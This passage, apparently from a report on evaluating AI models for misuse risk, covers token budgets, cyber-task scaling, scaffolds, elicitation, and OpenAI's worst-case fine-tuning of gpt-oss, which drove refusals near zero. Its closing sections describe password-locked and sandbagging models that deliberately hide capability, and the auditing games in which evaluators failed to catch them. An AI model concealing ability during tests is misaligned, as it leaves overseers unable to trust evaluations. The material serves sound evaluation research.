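Capable actors may also gain more than their skill suggests, because they already have what the model cannot provide. CSIS cites a 2025 paper on nuclear proliferation in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. An amateur with the same model would still have no fissile material. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

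Whether amateurs or experts matter more depends on how many there are and how much damage each could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% for a thousand amateurs, and from 30% to 35% for ten expert groups. On average, this adds nine successful attacks by amateurs and half an attack by experts. The experts account for more of the added harm only if one of their attacks does more than eighteen times the damage of an amateur's. To measure either change directly at the usual statistical standards (80% power and 5% significance), a trial would need more than a thousand participants or teams on each side, and there aren't that many expert teams to recruit.

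## How the compute allowed in a test changes the result

The criminal group with $20,000 and five days could pay for 500 attempts at $40 each, or for 50 attempts that each run ten times as long. The longer attempts would work better for some break-ins. Evaluators have the same choice but usually much less to spend. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), a safety evaluation typically has a budget of under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model.

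A test at one token budget measures performance at that budget. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens, 40% with 3 million and 50% with 10 million. An evaluator who stopped at 3 million would report 40%, which understates what the model can do with a larger budget, because some attempts ran out of tokens partway to a solution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, argues in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that a score is a lower bound if performance is still rising with the token budget. If performance has levelled off, the score is a reasonable estimate for somewhat larger budgets too, at least with the same scaffold.

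### How AISI measured the effect

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests with similar rules. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the other, The Last Ones, five models tried to break into a simulated corporate network with up to 100 million tokens.

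All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using whatever tools the task allows. The researchers then loosened the usual restrictions in three ways:

- **Larger budgets.** Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The count included everything the model read and wrote.
- **Context compaction.** A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, 200,000 tokens for the smallest in the study. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier turns and the scaffold replaced them with the summary. This let an attempt continue far beyond what the model could hold.
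- **Resubmission.** A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If it gave three or more equivalent answers in a row, a separate model that checked for repetition ended the attempt.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and it continued until it ran out of tokens or the repetition check stopped it. With what the researchers call oracle feedback, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, it was told how many points it had scored. AISI had run the cyber tests only with feedback.

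To draw the curve for an attempt i, let sᵢ be its final score, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the attempts. If one of four attempts succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 3 million, a third after 8 million and the last never, then S(t) is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million.

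This curve can never fall, because a success still counts even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The score for a small budget also comes from the early part of a long attempt. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might work differently, as a person would with a day instead of a week. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, raises this problem and recommends telling both agents and humans their budget in advance.

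To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end of the test, the researchers compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 1.5 points over the last doubling gives a slope of 5. The researchers treated a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth. This threshold is too fine for FrontierMath, where each model made only 60 attempts under each feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and is enough to give a slope of 5.5, so the curve counts as still rising.

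### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The gains in this table are averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
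| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks done by typing commands) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models (±11.0 and ±10.4 points). FrontierMath also had only twelve tasks, all public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off before the usual budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues don't know whether the cause was a lack of medical knowledge, poor grading or a scaffold that didn't suit the task.

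For the two software benchmarks, AISI reports a gain of about 25% from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' figures differ mostly because they started at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. The 7.3 million is also a high estimate of the usual budget. TerminalBench publishes time limits instead of token limits, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes.

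The 25% is probably a proportional increase. AISI gives a similar figure, 22%, for mathematics and academic questions, where the paper found average gains of about 12 percentage points. The average software score at the full budget was about 66%, so a proportional increase of 25% would be about 13 percentage points.

Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they checked for these benchmarks gave no token budget.

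Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks compared, including the capture-the-flag tasks. AISI also claims that newer models gain more from additional compute. This was clearest on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the rank correlation between release date and the steepness of the curve was 0.94. It was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A small budget therefore understates newer models' abilities more than older models' on some tasks, including cyber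 tasks, but not on all.

### Cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The authors note that they made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

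A larger token budget also lengthens time horizons. AISI reports that the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A practical reason for keeping the smaller cap, which AISI explains in a passage that METR quotes, is that without it success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate.

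The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in a paper earlier in 2026, consists of 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and then taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think they did so for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

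AISI compared how long each task takes humans with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't specify which quantity is raised to that power. With an exponent of 0.7, a task that takes humans ten times as long needs about 5 times the tokens if tokens grow as human time to that power, but about 27 times the tokens if human time grows as tokens to that power.

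AISI's examples fit the second reading better. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, so tokens grow faster than time, which they could not do under the first reading. The horizons also fit the second reading better, since they grew sevenfold on twenty times the tokens, an exponent on tokens of log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65.

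If the second reading is right and The Last Ones is typical, a 200-hour task would need between 300 million and 800 million tokens. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single starting point, and AISI reports a lot of variation around the trend. It is at least consistent with a result AISI cites from the research group Epoch, in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens on rebuilding software, a job that would take an engineer weeks.

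Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model might use more tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they need more human hours. A model can also use more tokens on the same task by thinking longer or trying again. AISI's power law concerns the first reason because it compares different tasks, so it doesn't imply that a model stuck on a one-hour task would solve it with a hundred times the tokens.

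### One long attempt or many short ones

An actor can spend tokens serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% in 5 attempts and 87% in 100. An evaluator who makes 5 attempts will therefore usually see only failures, even though an attacker who makes 100 will usually succeed. The criminal group's 500 attempts would give it a 39% chance of at least one success even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance.

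The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that the average success rate is 2% because the model succeeds 4% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts against a randomly chosen target is then 49%, and further attempts barely raise it. Evaluators therefore can't simply use an average over many tasks as the success rate for a single task in the formula. Outside a test, a failed attack may also alert the defenders.

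To compare the two ways of using compute, McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's full budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (scored as pass or fail) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
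| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the tokens across ten attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model answers a question without using tools. On the others, splitting helped only near the full token budget, because each short attempt still needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

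Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why long attempts behave differently from repeated short ones. The number of tokens a model needs to complete a given task varies fairly little, on a logarithmic scale, from one success to the next. If a break-in usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million will nearly always fail. The formula for independent attempts still applies, but p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is almost zero.

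Long attempts also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with repeated sampling on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. With repeated sampling, ten times the tokens always adds 400 points, because the larger set of samples has ten-to-one odds of including the best answer, and those odds correspond to 400 Elo points. Agents gained faster than this at first, but their rate of gain peaked and then declined, falling below that of repeated sampling past a certain budget. The paper uses the point where the two rates cross to decide how long each attempt should run and how many to run in parallel.

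### What a success costs

If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is C/p. AISI reports that, at 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of its cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. With a 2% success rate, $10 attempts would cost an average of $500 per success, but an attacker who spent $1,000 on a hundred attempts would still have a 13% chance of no success.

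A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per success. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested models that control robots. Of the three Anthropic models compared, Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token but cost $93.30 per success, because it succeeded only 24% of the time and took far more turns. Opus 5 cost $18.90 per success and Fable 5.1 cost $11.20. An evaluator who assumes that a poor attacker will use the model with the cheapest tokens may therefore choose the wrong model to test.

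AISI and Irregular also use cost per success to choose a token budget. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds and each success is expensive. With a very large one, most of the extra money goes on attempts that went wrong long before. Somewhere in between, the cost reaches a minimum. In this invented example, that happens at 10 million tokens:

| Token budget | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
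|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $4 | 10% | $40 |
| 50 million | $12 | 20% | $60 |

The minimum is a good guide to what an attacker trying to save money would do across many similar targets, but a test of an inability claim should continue past it. In the example, the success rate doubles between 10 and 50 million tokens, and the extra successes may come from tasks that no shorter attempt can solve. An attacker who wants one particular target will pay the $60.

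METR reviews several alternatives to measuring a score at a fixed budget. It writes s(x) for the score that an agent or a human reaches by spending x.

| Measure | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the plateau | The score once further spending adds little | The curve never levels off |
| Cost of a fixed score | The least spending that reaches a chosen score | The model can't reach the score at any price |
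| Returns to spending | How much the score rises as spending grows | The relationship has no consistent shape |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human | Agents are better at every budget |
| Cost relative to a human | How much more a human costs for the same score | The ratio changes with the chosen score |

The expenditure horizon is the newest of these. METR (2026) applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an agent's improvements stopped at 10%, for example, its horizon would be about $25,000, because human researchers would do better with any larger budget.

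Comparing models with humans is useful for assessing misuse because an attacker can hire people. A model that breaks into a system for $500 matters less if a freelancer would do it for $300, and much more if nobody would take the job. None of these measures includes the risk of arrest, which an attacker would also consider.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a full curve of performance against compute, which would let readers apply whichever measure suits the actor they have in mind. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Brown proposes that developers' preparedness frameworks also account for realistic high-compute use.

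### Whether feedback flatters the model

Some of these results are open to objection because the model is told when its answer is wrong and can try again, which is help a real attacker may not have. Comparing the two feedback conditions gives a partial check on this. All the figures are gains in percentage points, except the HealthBench gains from extra tokens, which are on that benchmark's own scale.

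| Benchmark | Extra tokens, with feedback | Extra tokens, without | Resubmission, with feedback | Resubmission, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.5 | 8.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| TerminalBench | 1.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

The objection is largely right for Humanity's Last Exam, where feedback accounts for nearly half of the gain from extra tokens and most of the gain from resubmission. On FrontierMath, nearly all the gain from extra tokens remains without feedback. Models working on mathematics or software can often check their own work by running code, so they depend less on feedback.

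Even the condition without feedback is more lenient than real use. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer a model submitted at any point, but a user with no answer key would have to decide which one to trust. When they counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

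*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes how an agent working on mathematics may have a correct proof in its memory but submit a flawed revision, which earns the same score as never finding a proof. More attempts do not necessarily help. A 2024 study that METR quotes found that when no automatic check exists, common ways of picking an answer from many samples stop improving after several hundred samples.

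Nobody has made this comparison for AISI's cyber tests, because all of those attempts had feedback. Real attackers do get a lot of feedback. They can see whether a password works, and they can practise on their own copy of the target's software as often as they like. But they may not learn whether the defenders have noticed them, and they can't repeat the final attack indefinitely. Oracle feedback is therefore realistic for finding a software flaw but too generous for a whole attack on a monitored network. It would be even more generous for laboratory work, where checking a single answer can take weeks.

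### Estimating large budgets from cheap runs

Evaluators who want to avoid paying for the largest runs can extend the straight line that success rates often follow when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a slope of about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase, so the line predicts 48% at 500 million. The line would also pass 100% at around 400 billion, so the rise has to slow down before then, and the smaller runs don't show where. Going from a $100 test to a $10 million attack is a hundred-thousandfold increase, which is much too far to extrapolate this way.

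Jorgensen and colleagues look at individual tasks instead. Averaging many abrupt curves can produce a smooth one. If one task needs about 1 million tokens, another 10 million and a third 100 million, the average success rate rises by about 33 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens, even though the model goes quickly from nearly always failing each task to nearly always succeeding. Fitting an S-shaped curve to each task makes better use of a small amount of data. The method could distinguish successive generations of models with only 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation made 5 attempts at each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so it could use more than a thousand times as many tokens.

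That makes the method useful for ranking models but much less useful for showing that a model can't do something. New models solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and Jorgensen and colleagues found these gains hard to predict. If no model has solved a task, there are no successes to fit a curve to. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep paying for longer runs.

### When to stop testing

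An evaluator has to decide how long each attempt may run and how many attempts to make. AISI reports that it is working on how long attempts should run by finding what it calls minimum informative budgets. To find them, it checks whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

An agent given a large allowance may stop before using it all. *Thinking Before Thinking* recommends reporting the fraction that the agent used. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use on programming tasks varies widely from run to run, and that runs which use more tokens don't succeed more often. This doesn't contradict AISI's results, because a confused agent can use many tokens without succeeding, and a higher cap may still allow other attempts that were nearly finished to succeed.

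Budget largely determines the number of attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models. AISI has released a free tool called optstop to avoid unnecessary attempts, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). After each batch of results, the tool calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate. It stops when this range is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when more data barely narrows it. In nine trials on public benchmarks, it would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts and changed the scores very little.

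Those benchmarks consisted mostly of short questions, and optstop does not control how many tokens each attempt gets. If every attempt ends at 1 million tokens, optstop will precisely estimate the score at that limit.

The main danger in stopping a test early is missing rare successes. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the estimate's range by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues for longer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents this as a safeguard for tests meant to detect even a single success. The nine trials never triggered the safeguard because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

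A simplified calculation shows that the safeguard can still miss rare successes. It assumes that every success rate is equally likely beforehand, whereas optstop uses a more elaborate model. If every attempt fails, the ordinary rule stops after about 80 attempts and the stricter one after about 420. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average would have about a two-in-three chance of failing all 420. An attacker who could afford 5,000 attempts with that model, as the group with $200,000 and 90 days could, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

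## How evaluators use tools, fine-tuning and red teams to find missed capability

If the criminal group's scaffold cut off the end of every task description, the model would probably fail all 5,000 attempts. An evaluator whose scaffold has the same fault may report the resulting failures as a limit of the model. Extra compute doesn't help here. Somebody has to read what the model did, work out why it failed and change the set-up.

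### From the first run to the final score

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft, and that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute's teams now share a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They look for obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

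In order, the work looks roughly like this:

1. Split the tasks into a development set, for trying things out, and a held-out set that nobody touches until the end.
2. Run the model on the development set, read its failures and fix the obvious ones.
3. Improve the prompts, for instance by asking for a plan or including a solved example.
4. Add tools and a scaffold, such as a command line, a web browser and a way to keep notes on long tasks. The scaffold may also generate several answers and choose one, or have copies of the model criticise each other.
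5. Fine-tune the model, if the actor in the threat profile could do so.
6. Run the finished set-up on the held-out tasks.

Held-out tasks matter because a scaffold that an evaluator has spent weeks adjusting to thirty tasks may work less well on others.

Evaluators have to judge what kind of failure they are looking at. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and one repair works everywhere. For example, the practice system may have crashed, or the agent may have given up with most of its token budget left. Other failures look like real limits, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea and no obvious change helps. Trade-offs fall in between. A browser that can't display one website is easy to repair for that site, but the next site may need a different repair. On the held-out tasks, evaluators repair the spurious failures and leave the real ones. They need to decide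 beforehand how to handle trade-offs, because the choice can change the score a lot.

Suppose that a model solves 10 of 40 held-out tasks. Of its 30 failures, ten are spurious, five are trade-offs and fifteen are real.

| Treatment of the failures | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all | 10 | 25% |
| Repair the spurious ones and rerun, with half succeeding | 15 | 37.5% |
| Count the spurious ones as successes | 20 | 50% |
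| Count the trade-offs as successes too | 25 | 62.5% |

Successes can also be spurious, because the scoring software may accept a wrong answer or the model may have memorised a published solution. An evaluator who looks for only one kind of error will bias the score, upward if they check only the failures and downward if they check only the successes.

### What a better scaffold adds

Published scores for the same model can differ between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress between models.

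Some of the largest score differences arise when a scaffold is poorly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a study in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Some of the measured difference between scaffolds is due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*'s experiments on 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold twice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, which is four of the 15 tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks.

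In the largest of these experiments, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold had very little effect. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Even 0.3% corresponds to a typical difference between scaffolds of up to about 2.7 percentage points, given that the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25, but that is still far below 27 points.

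Newer models may also depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus. The Claude range combines Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so part of the difference within it may come from the model rather than the scaffold.

Scaffolds have a clearer effect on the tokens and time a task takes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking work, likewise found that scaffolds had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. An attacker with a fixed budget gets roughly twice as many successes from a scaffold that halves the tokens per success, even if the success rate stays the same.

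For general software work, evaluators seem to gain most from getting one competent scaffold to work properly. Specialised tools can still make a large difference, as Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Converting gains into training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with some enhancement, such as a web browser or a better prompt. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is

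C′ / C.

If a model with a browser matches a plain model trained with five times the compute, the browser's gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They usually derived a lower bound on the gain by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second, fine-tuned model picked the best. Together they beat a plain 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

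| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
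| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements studied gained more than 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This matters for threat profiles because an actor who could never afford to train a frontier model can afford most of these enhancements.

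The unit applies only to the task measured, so a model with a gain of 20 on mathematics doesn't necessarily match one with 20 times the training compute on other tasks. Exact estimates also require a guess about how scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale and got a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of fine-tuning and voting, but they acknowledged that some estimates made this way were implausible.

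The numbers are also from 2023, and developers have since built many of these enhancements into their models. Adding a browser to a model that can already use one probably won't produce another 20-fold gain.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tested how much an attacker could add to the model's capabilities by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch.

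The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. For biology, they then trained the model on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

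The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both fields. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They also compared the model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts where scores were available.

In biology the training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the tasks. The model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

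The model barely improved in cybersecurity. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. In 74% of cases the model didn't try to use its browser. Three other methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They thought this was feasible for someone searching open-source code in private, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

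OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

This is a much more serious test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, which is what earlier open-weight developers had reported. The limitations Wallace and colleagues list are small training sets, simple scaffolds and the decision not to restore biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence that restoring the texts would not easily improve performance, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such filtering. The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If that assessment missed some of o3's ability, a model that scored slightly lower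 could still be above the threshold.

The comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rivals, so part of its lead comes from that extra effort.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, but a novice couldn't have done this training. The training fits the threshold only if a skilled group does it and then shares the resulting model, which is one way of borrowing a resource. This is a reasonable upper bound for novices, and Wallace and colleagues treat it as one.

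### Checking a method against a known answer

OpenAI's researchers could not know how much ability their training had failed to bring out. To measure this, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. They make one by training a capable model to perform below its ability, then test which elicitation methods recover the lost performance.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code, and multiple-choice questions.

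A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own real ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which, given this result, might leave some ability hidden.

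When nobody can demonstrate a task but people can still tell a right answer from a wrong one, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues built similar models in 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used such models in a contest between two teams. A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them (Cedar and Oak) underperformed on purpose, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team of the same size played the evaluators. It had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading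 transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

The evaluators lost, and in the first round they classified only one of the five models correctly. They failed to identify Cedar as a sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. One of the harmless models was a small standard model padded with layers that did nothing. Prompting misled the evaluators badly, because irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a harmless model's score as much as they raised a sandbagger's.

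Training worked much better. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task exposed Cedar in the second round. It would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but Oak underperformed only on a hacking test that involved tools, and the evaluators ran out of time before they could set up training for that test. They got two out of five right in the end. Training on a different task from the one tested did not work against a model that hid a single skill, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either sandbagger.

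One harmless model also gained 10 points from a single demonstration. This is a false alarm for evaluators looking for sandbagging, but it doesn't matter to those who only want to know what a model can do after fine-tuning. Oak did only 13 points better with its password, so training seems to have added ability as well as uncovering it. Its higher score after training is the relevant one if the actor can fine-tune the model, but it overstates the danger if the actor only has an account with the developer.

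These results come from models that people deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than ones that hide ability without being deliberately trained to. They also could not estimate detection rates because they had only ten models and one team of evaluators. More recent work examines models' internal workings. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) aims to find the mechanism behind sandbagging so that auditors can switch it off, but cautions that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train sandbagging that resists auditors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) has a similar aim, and notes that detectors based on internal activity vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

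### How much a failed search is worth

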